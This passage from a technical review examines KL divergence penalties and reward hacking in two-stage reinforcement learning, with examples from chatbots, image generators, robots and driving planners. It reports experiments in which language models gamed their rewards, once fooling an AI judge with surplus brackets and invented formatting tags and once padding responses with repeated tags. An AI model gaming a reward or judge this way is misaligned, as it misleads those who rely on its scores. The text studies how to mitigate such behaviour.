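Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurements in 2022. They used a large "gold" preference model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on its ratings. When they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at the same divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

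Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report something similar for image generators. Their reference was the pretrained generator, with no auxiliary reward. When they rewarded it for drawing the right objects in the right arrangement, it left out backgrounds and repeated a few simple compositions. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but generators with comparable rewards showed similar faults with and without it. They judged this by looking at the images and don't give measurements for it.

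The tilting formula partly explains this. The optimal policies for different values of β form a path that starts at the first policy and moves towards higher main reward. Training without a penalty can follow much the same path. In that case, β only determines where training ends, and a policy that reaches a given reward will have the same faults whether it was trained with or without the penalty.

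Liang and colleagues got better results by adding a second reward, based on human preferences. The generator still included the required objects but drew richer scenes. The shortcuts could still return if training went on long enough, and Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping early.

Other experiments show more benefit than early stopping would explain. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a KL penalty with no penalty and with their own method. The KL penalty discouraged moving away from a reference model that had learned from example answers or instructions. For the chatbots, they tuned the strength of each method and used the win rate in training to decide when to stop each run early. The table gives the chatbot's win rate against reference answers, then accuracy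 on school mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Second stage | Chatbot, 3 | Mathematics, exact checker, 0.5 | Mathematics, exact checker, 1.5 | Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 | Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
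| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The last column shows clear exploitation. The reward came from a small language model that compared each answer with the correct one and gave a score from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the model being trained learned to fool this judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. Replacing the judge with an exact checker left much less to exploit, and the same kind of penalty then lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points.

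The chatbot column is the best evidence that a penalty can do more than delay exploitation, because early stopping alone gave a win rate 8.6 points lower. The 8.6-point figure comes from one model size, but the two smaller chatbots showed the same pattern.

### Penalising sharp peaks instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues based their method on the idea that exploits tend to be fragile. If a particular arrangement of brackets fools the judge, a slightly different one may not, so the reward has a sharp peak at the exploit. A good answer should still score well after small changes. They subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the policy gradient, the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. This steers training towards flatter regions of the reward.

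The algorithm computes one gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes a second gradient, and uses the difference between the two to adjust the update. In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still much less than the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

This method does not keep the new policy close to the first one, but in these tests it prevented exploitation better than the KL penalty did. However, it would not preserve a walking style or a safe habit, because a policy can abandon either and still be on a flat part of the main reward. It could also favour a faulty reward if that reward is flat. The hatch is a plausible example, since the robot gets 5 points no matter how it opens it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not encounter it. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language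 models choose from a list of words.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which have the same theoretical optimum as a weaker penalty. A small summarising model trained with resets won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2% with a fixed reference policy, and no choice of β closed the gap. They found that the gradient shrank late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, and that the preference model was more accurate on the new policy's answers at that point. So the path of training can matter even when the theoretical optimum is the same. Resets brought no benefit with one larger model.

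### The penalty needs a competent reference

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, reused four of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings with weaker reference policies. One policy imitated only a few demonstrations of driving, another imitated only a few demonstrations of insulin control, and a third imitated real pandemic strategies. The fourth was trained to water only some of the tomatoes. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to using a first policy with its own objective, although watering some of the plants is part of the main task and not a separate goal such as safety.

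They tried the best of the divergence penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, and concluded that the reference policies were not good enough for any of them to work well. A penalty that keeps a policy near poor behaviour can prevent a disaster, but it also prevents much of the possible improvement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got more out of the same references by using them to find errors in the reward. Their method repeats three steps:

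1. Train a policy on the current version of the main reward.
2. Collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and the reference policy's.
3. Learn a correction to the reward from those preferences.

The correction stays close to zero wherever the original reward already ranked the two behaviours correctly. Where the original reward ranked them wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour instead of raising it for the better one. For the delivery robot, this would mean removing the points for opening the hatch at the wrong door and leaving the rest of the reward unchanged.

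The resulting policies outperformed the reference in all four settings. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised network, because the reference only has to provide a contrast. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, and real people would probably give noisier answers. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance.

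### Penalising only suspicious samples

An ordinary KL penalty makes no distinction between honest and dishonest ways of earning reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, express this as a ratio. For any two outputs x and y, the optimal second policy satisfies

π₂(x) / π₂(y) = ( π₁(x) / π₁(y) ) · exp( ( r_main(x) − r_main(y) ) / β )

The penalty is needed when the main reward ranks two outputs wrongly. When the ranking is correct, the penalty only slows down a useful change, so He et al. apply it to just the most suspicious outputs, about 10% of each batch.

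Researchers trained an image generator with its pretrained version as the initial reference. To find suspicious images, they compared the main reward with two other reward models, used for nothing else in training. An image that beat 95% of its batch on the main reward but, on average, only 40% on the other two got a suspicion score of 0.55. The penalty applied to the images with the highest suspicion scores. The researchers also reset the reference whenever the divergence passed a threshold or after a set number of steps, and gave extra credit to good images that differed from the rest of their group.

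One task rewarded legible text in the image, and the other rewarded the correct objects and arrangement. The table compares each main reward with HPSv3, a measure of human preference not used in training.

| Second stage | Text, main reward | Text, preference score | Objects, main reward | Objects, preference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
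| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with credit for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Training with the selective penalty reached almost the same main reward as training with no penalty, but people would probably prefer its images. By contrast, Liang and colleagues found that when training with an ordinary penalty reached the same reward as training with none, the images had the same faults. The selective penalty probably does better because the two extra reward models supply information about quality that the first policy and the main reward lack.

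The selective method did not eliminate exploitation. On the object task, its preference score stayed below the starting model's. The ordinary penalty raised the preference score but gave a lower main reward. Which result is better depends on how much the objects matter compared with how the image looks.

He and colleagues also tested whether the generator could draw exactly ten objects after training on one to nine. The starting model succeeded only 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a strong uniform penalty (β = 0.04), 28% with no penalty, and 38% with the selective method. The uniform penalty had therefore suppressed a useful new ability as well as the exploits.

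### When the first policy was trained on an auxiliary reward

None of these experiments used a first policy trained on a separate auxiliary reward, so the effect of such a policy on exploitation has to be worked out from the theory, starting with the ratio formula. Suppose the delivery robot can deliver a parcel properly, open its hatch at a nearer but wrong door, or rush through a crowd to deliver sooner. The auxiliary reward penalises only rushing, and the faulty main reward is slightly higher for either shortcut than for a proper delivery. Stage one uses a temperature of α = 1.

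| | Proper delivery | Wrong door | Rushing through a crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary reward | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Main reward | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| First policy | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Second policy, β = 2 | 0.366 | 0.604 | 0.030 |
| Second policy, β = 1 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| Second policy, β = 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 |

The auxiliary reward was meant to discourage rushing, and the penalty keeps rushing rare at all three strengths. But no value of β makes a proper delivery more likely than one to the wrong door, because the first policy makes both equally likely and the main reward is higher for the wrong door. Raising β only brings the robot closer to choosing between the two at random.

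A first policy that had practised proper deliveries would do better. If it delivered to the right door 99 times as often as to the wrong one, the second policy would still choose the right door about 36 times as often as the wrong one at β = 1. The positive results with chatbots don't transfer directly to the two-stage recipe because a chatbot's reference has learned from examples of good answers, so its probabilities already favour honest ways of earning the main reward.

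Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is also harder to use here. If the first policy never delivers anything, the bound gives no guarantee for policies that do, and a few accidental deliveries would be too little data to estimate the correlation r.

The first policy may also have learned to exploit the auxiliary reward. Suppose that reward deducts points for every near miss recorded by a sensor on the front of the robot. The robot could avoid the deductions by reversing through crowds, so that the sensor faces away from the people it nearly hits. If the first policy reverses 99% of the time, the penalty subtracts about 4.6β for each step the second policy drives forwards in a crowd. This discourages the second policy from abandoning the exploit, and the main reward gives it no incentive to turn round unless reversing slows the robot down.

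Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking compares the second policy only with the first. If the robot was already reversing through crowds after stage one, it can keep doing so without performing worse than the first policy, so this would not count as reward hacking. Engineers therefore need to check the first policy against the true goal before they freeze it.

A second stage can inherit unwanted behaviour from the first policy. The racing program GT Sophy, for example, had a habit of cutting across the grass. Residual-MPPI removed most of this by using a new reward that directly penalised leaving the track. Without such a reward, staying close to Sophy's original actions would have favoured cutting across the grass.

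## Does it make training more stable?

A divergence penalty has rescued some training runs from collapse and caused others to collapse. "Stability" can also mean several different things:

- A run avoids collapse, in which the reward suddenly falls and stays low.
- Repeated runs with different random seeds end with similar policies.
- The policy keeps what stage one taught it.

Training can have some of these kinds of stability without the others. If a delivery robot gradually stops avoiding collisions in every run, no run collapses and all the runs give similar results, but the benefit of stage one is lost.

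There is some theoretical reason to expect a penalty to reduce variation between runs. Suppose two corridors are equally fast. Without a penalty, any way of dividing trips between them is optimal, so different runs can learn different splits. Adding a penalty leaves only one optimal policy, which keeps the first policy's proportions. The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. Runs with a penalty ended up much alike in simulated football, but varied widely with one of the penalties in the traffic simulator. Most of the other evidence is about collapse and forgetting.

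### What can go wrong at the switch

Many algorithms train a policy alongside a value function, called the critic, which predicts future reward. The policy shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly. At the end of stage one, the delivery robot's critic predicts collisions and near misses but not parcel deliveries. If the engineers keep this critic, it may score staying parked above setting off, and the first updates of stage two will push the robot towards parking. If they replace it with a new network, its scores will be arbitrary at first. Either critic can ruin a good policy before learning to predict the new reward.

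Uchendu and Xiao (2022), in *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, trained a policy on recorded data to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. When they continued training it with a randomly initialised critic and no divergence penalty, its performance dropped immediately and never recovered.

Jump-Start RL freezes the old policy and uses it as a guide. The guide controls the first part of each episode to bring the robot closer to its goal, then a new policy takes over. As the new policy improves, the guide controls less of each episode, until the new policy controls all of it. The method has no divergence penalty. It works only if the guide explores better than random actions would, so a first policy that has learned to stay parked would be useless as a guide.

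A divergence penalty can limit the damage from a bad critic. Suppose the first policy keeps its speed at a blind corner 10% of the time, and the new critic overrates keeping speed by 2 points. By the tilting formula, a policy fully optimised against this critic will keep its speed 15% of the time if the penalty weight β is 4, 45% if β is 1, and almost always if β is 0.1. The penalty therefore protects the first policy only if β is large enough compared with the critic's errors.

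Another solution is to train the critic before updating the policy, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues did with their walking robots. *EVPO* (2026) tested this on the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake. One version trained the critic alone for 200 steps. Another ignored the critic's predictions for the first 25 or 50 steps and used the average return of each batch instead. Both consistently improved on the standard algorithm. These tests used a single reward, so they show that an untrained critic does harm, but not whether a critic trained on an old reward does too.

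The policy may not need to wait for a new critic to warm up if something else limits how much the policy changes. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), the first policy learned by imitation, and a new critic was then warmed up for only 0.5% of the training steps. Letting the critic influence the policy during the warm-up generally improved later results. The policy also kept imitating its training data during the warm-up, which probably limited the critic's influence.

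Keeping an old critic may bring little benefit even if the reward stays the same. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained critics with randomly initialised ones on six simulated robot-arm tasks. Both started with the same first policy, which was trained by imitation. The pretrained critic gave little or no improvement and made learning worse in several tasks.

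Dong and colleagues explain that the pretrained critic predicts how well the first policy would do after each action, but stage two requires predictions of how well an improved policy would do. The mismatch remained even when the first policy succeeded almost every time. Collecting experience from several different imitation policies improved performance by an average of 26% over using the pretrained critic.

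The random critics in these tests did not cause the kind of collapse that Uchendu and Xiao saw, possibly because the algorithm could add only a capped correction to the first policy's actions. In the two-stage recipe, an old critic's estimates would be wrong for the new reward as well as the new policy, so there is even less reason to keep it. GRPO and similar algorithms avoid the problem because they have no critic and instead compare several answers to the same question.

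### When is the first policy worth protecting?

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that learn from recorded data and then continue learning by trial and error. They split the best return reached in the second stage into three parts:

best return = starting level + stability + plasticity

The starting level is the first policy's return or the average return in the recorded data, whichever is higher. Stability is the lowest return during the second stage minus the starting level, or zero if the return never falls below that level. Plasticity is the highest return minus the lowest. Suppose the first policy's return is 60 and the average return in the recorded data is 40. If the return falls to 45 and then climbs to 90, stability is −15 and plasticity is 45.

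The three regimes depend on whether the first policy performs better than the recorded data, about as well, or worse. Li, Ni and colleagues predicted that the second stage should protect the first policy or the data, whichever is better. They tested this in 63 combinations of task, data and pretraining method, with 10 random seeds each. They trained the first policies by imitation or reinforcement learning on the recorded data, and the reward was the same in both stages.

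| First policy compared with its data | Predicted best approach | Combinations | Prediction correct | Opposite result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Protect the policy | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | Either | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Worse | Keep training on the data | 23 | 19 | 1 |

To protect the policy, the study either let it collect 5,000 steps of new experience before the first update or kept the pretraining algorithm's own safeguards. These safeguards discourage unfamiliar actions and are the closest thing in the study to a divergence penalty. When the first policy was better than the data it was trained on, collecting experience first worked better in 27 of 32 combinations. The safeguards reduced the early drop in performance but also limited later improvement, and they did better only when the first policy was already close to optimal.

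The critic's errors followed the same pattern. In a typical case where the first policy was worse than its data, training without the old data raised the critic's error on those data above 1,000, and its predictions diverged. Where the first policy was better than its data, the error peaked near 100 and the predictions did not diverge.

This framework needs some adjustment for the two-stage recipe because it measures only the return on the main task. A careful robot that has never delivered a parcel scores about zero on that measure, so the framework would give little reason to protect its policy. Engineers protect that policy because it is cautious, and they would have to measure the auxiliary return throughout stage two to find out whether the caution survives.

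When the first policy was worse than its data, restarting from a random network worked better than keeping the pretrained one in 13 of 23 combinations. The two-stage recipe can still use the first policy after a restart. The new network learns the main task and is penalised for leaving the frozen first policy, as SaGui's student was.

### Runs that collapsed without a penalty

Even a tiny penalty can keep training from collapsing. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. The reference was the frozen starting model, which they had not trained on an auxiliary reward. Training easily collapsed without a penalty but did not collapse with β = 0.0001, and the average score of a 2-billion-parameter model rose from 23.3 to 35.4. They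 show only one training curve for each setting, so it's unclear how often a run without the penalty would collapse.

The penalty did not prevent reward exploitation. In one version of the task, the model had to describe what it saw before answering, but it sometimes left the description empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes lengthened its responses by repeating the formatting tags.

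*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) found a much larger effect in a simpler task. A small network had to output a string of binary symbols in reverse, and it earned a reward only if the whole string was correct. The network started from scratch, so there was no first policy. Instead, the penalty was for moving away from a snapshot of the policy taken just before each batch of answers, with β = 0.04. The table shows the percentage of strings with at least one mistake, averaged over 20 random seeds.

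| Training method | 7 symbols | 8 symbols | 9 symbols | 10 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with the penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without it | 66.6 | 92.5 | Over 95 | Over 95 |
| Target Policy Optimization | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

In this experiment, GRPO made several updates from each batch of answers. Without the penalty, the policy could move far from the one that generated the batch, making those answers unreliable for computing further updates. Target Policy Optimization applies the tilting formula to each group of answers, with the snapshot as the reference, and trains the network to match the result. Removing the snapshot from the formula raised the error on 10 symbols from 7.4% to over 99%.

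Like any reference that moves with the policy, a snapshot guards against sudden changes but not against gradual forgetting.

A penalty weight of 0.0001 hardly changes the optimal policy, so it is surprising that it could prevent a collapse. At that weight, the penalty for a divergence of 10,000 nats is only one point of reward. The penalty may still matter because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If every answer fails, the reward contributes no gradient, and only the penalty updates the model.

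Another of Kaddour's tests fits this explanation. Ignoring every group whose answers all received the same reward, which also removed the penalty's effect on those groups, raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%.

A penalty does not prevent every kind of collapse. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from answers written by much older versions of itself. With a KL penalty towards a reference model (β = 0.001), training still eventually collapsed, and the best accuracy before the collapse was lower than without the penalty.

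### A penalty that small models could not satisfy

The first stage of SCoRe teaches a model to correct its answers while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write programs. The penalty's reference was again the starting model, which had not been trained on an auxiliary reward. The KL divergence of the first attempt exploded and the reward fell to zero. When they removed the penalty on the first attempt, training did not collapse.

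They suggest that Qwen, the small model, couldn't change its second attempt without also changing its first. When Qwen's second attempt was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for the larger Gemini 1.5 Flash. The reward pushed the model to change its second attempt, while the penalty discouraged it from changing the first.

To test this, Cho, Kang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on examples in which the second attempt came from Gemini and differed from the first. This copy did not collapse, even with a penalty weight of 0.25. The result supports their explanation, but the examples covered the same set of programming problems, which may also have made rewards easier to earn.

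A 1-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed quickly with the penalty and eventually collapsed without it too. Cho, Kang and colleagues blame the reward, which a program earned only by passing every test, so a weak model received almost no guidance. Their own method rewards each test passed. It also rewards good first attempts directly instead of restricting how much they change, and keeps only a light KL penalty (β = 0.01). With this method, Qwen solved 45.0% of the test problems on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second.

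### Overconfident first policies

A first policy can also make training unstable by being too sure of itself. Robot policies often draw each action from a bell curve. If the first policy has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the new policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

KL(π ‖ π₁) = log( σ₁/σ ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₁)² ) / (2σ₁²) − 1/2

If both policies have the same standard deviation, only (μ − μ₁)² / (2σ₁²) remains. Halving both standard deviations therefore quadruples the penalty for the same shift in the mean. If only the first policy becomes narrower, the penalty for that shift still quadruples, and there is an additional penalty because the new policy is wider than the first.

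Suppose the delivery robot needs to steer around a box that was not there in stage one. Each degree of turning earns 0.25 points, and β is 1.

| Standard deviation of both policies | Penalty for turning 4° | Pull back at 4° (points per degree) | Best turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4° |
| 2° | 2 | 1 | 1° |
| 1° | 8 | 4 | 0.25° |
| 0.1° | 800 | 400 | 0.0025° |

In the last row, the robot can hardly steer, and training may not settle on the best turn, which is tiny. If each update moves the steering by 0.1 times the pull, a robot that is 4° too far to the left moves 40° to the right. It is then 36° too far to the right, and the next update sends it 324° too far to the left. Engineers usually limit the size of updates, which prevents these swings but does not remove their cause.

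Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that this problem occurs in practice. They trained the first policies by imitation, then penalised divergence from them in the second stage. The imitation networks became more certain in states far from the demonstrations, so the penalty was strongest where the first policy was least reliable.

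In one experiment, Rudner and colleagues fixed the first policy's average actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only its variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the policy updates grew, training became unstable and returns got worse. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

Setting a minimum variance limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the new policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar states. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process as the first policy. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They compared it with several neural networks on a task where a simulated hand opens a door. Every first policy had the same average actions, and the networks had a minimum variance of about 0.01. The second policy opened the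 door almost every time with the Gaussian process's uncertainty, but at most 20% of the time with the networks' uncertainty.

A first policy trained by reinforcement learning on an auxiliary reward could have the same defect, especially without an entropy bonus. Before freezing the policy, engineers could check its standard deviation in situations that arise only in the main task, such as stopping at a door.

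### What decides the outcome

The breadth of the first policy matters because a fixed reference can protect only behaviour it already has. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examined language models that lose abilities they gained earlier in the same training run. It used the model's initial policy as the reference, with a penalty weight β of 0.001 or 0.01. In mathematics, both penalties limited improvement, yet the models still forgot more than models that rehearsed their own successful answers. In programming, the initial model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited further gains.

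The penalty can hurt performance when the first policy is narrow. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a robot navigation policy that had first learned by imitation. Removing the KL penalty improved performance, probably because the policy could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in the original data. Freezing part of the network and limiting the size of each update kept training stable instead.

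The penalty weight β can be too high or too low. In *ARMOR*, the reference was the best policy found so far, and the experiments continued training from the point where over-optimisation began. With β = 1, the model stopped improving. Smaller values let it learn, but it could still collapse onto a few shortcuts that the reference used occasionally, because reverse KL barely penalises a policy for dropping the reference's other methods.

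The first policy's confidence in unfamiliar states also affects the critic, because the critic's predictions include future penalties. Rudner and colleagues found that a smaller variance makes the critic's updates explode as well. If steering around the box incurs a penalty of 800, the critic will learn to give a low value to every route that might lead there, even when a delivery worth 5 points is just past the box. Training the critic before the policy changes would not solve this, since it would learn the wrong values from the start.

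## Is it better than adding the rewards together, and which should come first?

At the exact optimum, the two-stage recipe can give the same policy as training once on a weighted sum of the rewards, whichever reward comes first. Real training usually stops short of that optimum, so the order can matter a lot. Freitag and colleagues reverse the recipe's order, training robots on the task first and adding rewards for good behaviour, such as smooth movement, later. Their method has no divergence penalty, but they compare it directly with training on the sum.

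### Collecting behaviour points by standing still

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per step for progress towards a door and loses 0.5 for the energy used in moving. If the behaviour weight w is 0.25, useful movement earns 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 per step, and standing still earns nothing. But an untrained robot moves at random and makes no progress on average, so moving earns it −0.125 per step. The quickest way to raise its reward is to move less, and once it stands still, it can't discover that moving towards the door earns more.

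Something like this seems to have happened in three of the simulated control tasks, which involved spinning an object with a finger and running with two different bodies. Agents trained on the sum all finished with a full reward between 0.42 and 0.47, with almost no variation between random seeds. An earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025), found that these agents never learned the tasks and got most of their reward from the behaviour term.

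### Phasing in the behaviour terms

Freitag and colleagues start with w = 0, so only the task reward counts. The switch to stage two is automatic and depends on the average task reward over the last 1,000 steps. They smooth this average and fit a line to its recent history with Huber regression, which gives less weight to outliers than ordinary regression does. Stage two begins when the slope has stayed below 0.001 for ten steps in a row, provided that the task reward is more than 1.5 times what random actions earned at the start. Without that condition, the switch could happen during the flat stretch before learning begins instead of the plateau after it.

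The weight w then rises steadily from zero to its target over 200,000 steps. If the target is 0.5, w is 0.125 after 50,000 steps.

The algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and the related TD3, learn partly from a replay buffer of past experience. Normally each stored step has a single reward, which becomes outdated when the reward function changes. Freitag and colleagues store the task and behaviour rewards separately and recompute the sum whenever the algorithm reuses a step. If a step earned 1 for the task and −0.5 for behaviour, its reward is 1 in stage one, 0.81 when w is 0.125 and 0.25 when w reaches 0.5. The critic can therefore relearn the value of the robot's past actions under the new reward before the robot gathers new experience.

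Stage two continues training the same network, with no frozen reference policy. The task reward stays in the sum so that the policy is still rewarded for doing the task.

### Results against the sum

The tests covered 12 control tasks, four robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, and a mobile robot that drives around obstacles. The behaviour terms penalised large or jerky actions, and the mobile robot also had to keep to a set speed and path. The table combines results from SAC and TD3, with three seeds for each.

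| Tests | Behaviour weight | Measure | Sum from the start | Task first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control tasks | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Control tasks | 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.25 | Full reward | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Mobile robot | Average of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |

Task-first training helped most where the behaviour terms had blocked learning. On ManiSkill3, all of the rise in full reward came from one task, pulling a cube with a tool, where agents trained on the sum had scored about zero. Small gains and losses on the other three tasks cancelled out. Success must have improved on at least one of those three as well, because one task out of four can add at most 25 points to the average success rate. On the mobile robot, the task-first version of TD3 matched or beat ordinary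 TD3 on success but earned slightly less full reward.

At a weight of 0.75, every method fell to nearly 0% success on ManiSkill3. The delivery robot example may explain this, since useful movement at that weight earns 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 per step, which makes standing still the best policy. Learning the task first can keep a robot from getting stuck on the way to a good policy, but it can't help if doing nothing earns the most under the full reward. A penalty for diverging from the stage-one policy might have preserved some of the skill, but Freitag and colleagues didn't test one.

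They did keep one part of the mobile robot's task reward, the bonus for reaching the goal, at full value in both stages. When they let this bonus shrink as w rose, the SAC version learned the task less well, and focusing on the behaviour terms became more rewarding.

### Which parts of the method matter

The exact timing of the switch made little difference. Freitag and colleagues compared three automatic switching rules against fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps. Only the earliest switch did noticeably worse, and even that beat training on the sum of the rewards. Changing the reward instantly worked almost as well as changing it gradually, although slower changes tended to do slightly better. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the switch is gentle because the full reward still contains the task reward.

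The evidence that keeping the replay buffer helps is mixed. In a test with two seeds on two tasks, emptying the buffer at the switch made training less steady but left final performance about the same. The robot may have kept much of the buffer's benefit because w rose slowly, which gave it time to collect new experience while the task still dominated. In the 2025 experiments, which used four seeds, emptying the buffer had little effect on control tasks but greatly reduced success on the mobile robot. Resetting the networks did lasting harm in the 2025 control tasks but only brief harm in the later test.

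### The cost of starting with caution

Auxiliary-first training keeps the two rewards from competing in stage one, but it may leave the robot with little experience that is useful for the task. Freitag and colleagues left a collision penalty out of the mobile robot's reward because it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy. Crashing already ended the episode, and with it the robot's chance of the goal bonus.

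The divergence penalty can make this problem worse. Suppose the first policy delivers parcels well but cuts through a crowd on 5% of trips. Eliminating those trips requires a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats. If the first policy is instead perfectly safe but completes a delivery on only 1% of trips, delivering every time requires 4.6 nats, about 90 times as much. This difference favours learning the task first.

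The argument for starting with safety is that a robot trained on the task first may do a lot of damage while it learns. This matters little in a simulator, but a company training robots around people may have to put safety first.

### Running before walking

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares both orders for self-driving cars. Its driving planners were built on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The planners first learned to imitate human drivers, then went through two stages of reinforcement learning.

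The "Run" stage rewards a standard driving score. This score multiplies ratings for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of other qualities, in which progress counts for 5/12. The score includes safety, but progress is the easiest part to improve. The "Walk" stage gives no planning reward to a trajectory that causes a collision or leaves the road. It rewards other trajectories for safety and for finishing near the point a human driver reached.

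This design has the same structure as the two-stage recipe, with progress in place of the auxiliary reward. Reinforcement learning produced the first policy, and the Walk stage penalises KL divergence from it. Ye and colleagues report that training collapsed when they removed the KL term.

They first ran a toy experiment, training two copies of the same imitation model for three epochs (passes through the data), one on each reward. The Run copy quickly made more progress, but it crashed and left the road more often, and its overall score fell below the starting model's. The Walk copy stayed safe but improved slowly, because it explored only plans close to its existing ones.

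They then compared different orders on AutoDrive-P³, a planner that writes its path as text. All scores are out of 100.

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
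| Walk, then Run | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

Run-then-Walk got the best overall score with five epochs of reinforcement learning, half as many as the Walk-then-Run planner. But it did slightly worse on all three safety measures, so its lead comes entirely from progress. Someone who weights collisions more heavily than the overall score does could reasonably prefer the opposite order.

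A second planner, ReCogDrive, showed the reverse trade-off. It scored 90.6 overall after its original training, which mixed the two objectives for ten epochs. After six epochs of Run-then-Walk it scored 91.0, with better safety and slightly less progress. Run-then-Walk also improved both planners' overall scores on two other benchmarks. Ye and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between seeds, so a gap as small as 0.4 points could be chance. They also don't report tuning the balance of the mixed objective for AutoDrive-P³, so its score of 85.9 is weak evidence of how well adding the rewards can work.

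Their theory shows how a KL penalty can keep the progress from stage one while leaving room to fix safety. Let κ be the average KL divergence between the Walk and Run policies over whole plans. By Pinsker's inequality, average progress, measured from 0 to 1, can fall by at most √(κ/2). Reducing the probability of a particular failure by d requires a κ of at least 2d². If κ is 0.02, progress can fall by at most 0.1, and so can the probability of any particular failure. Training may not find the safety fix even when κ allows it, and setting a penalty weight doesn't guarantee a particular κ.

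Ye and colleagues sample a group of eight plans per scene and reinforce the better ones. They also calculate how often a group will include a safe plan with good progress. If the first policy produces such a plan 1% of the time, only 8% of groups contain at least one. If it produces one 30% of the time, 94% of groups do. The same calculation applies to a cautious delivery robot that hardly ever reaches a door.

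### A safety-led start that helped

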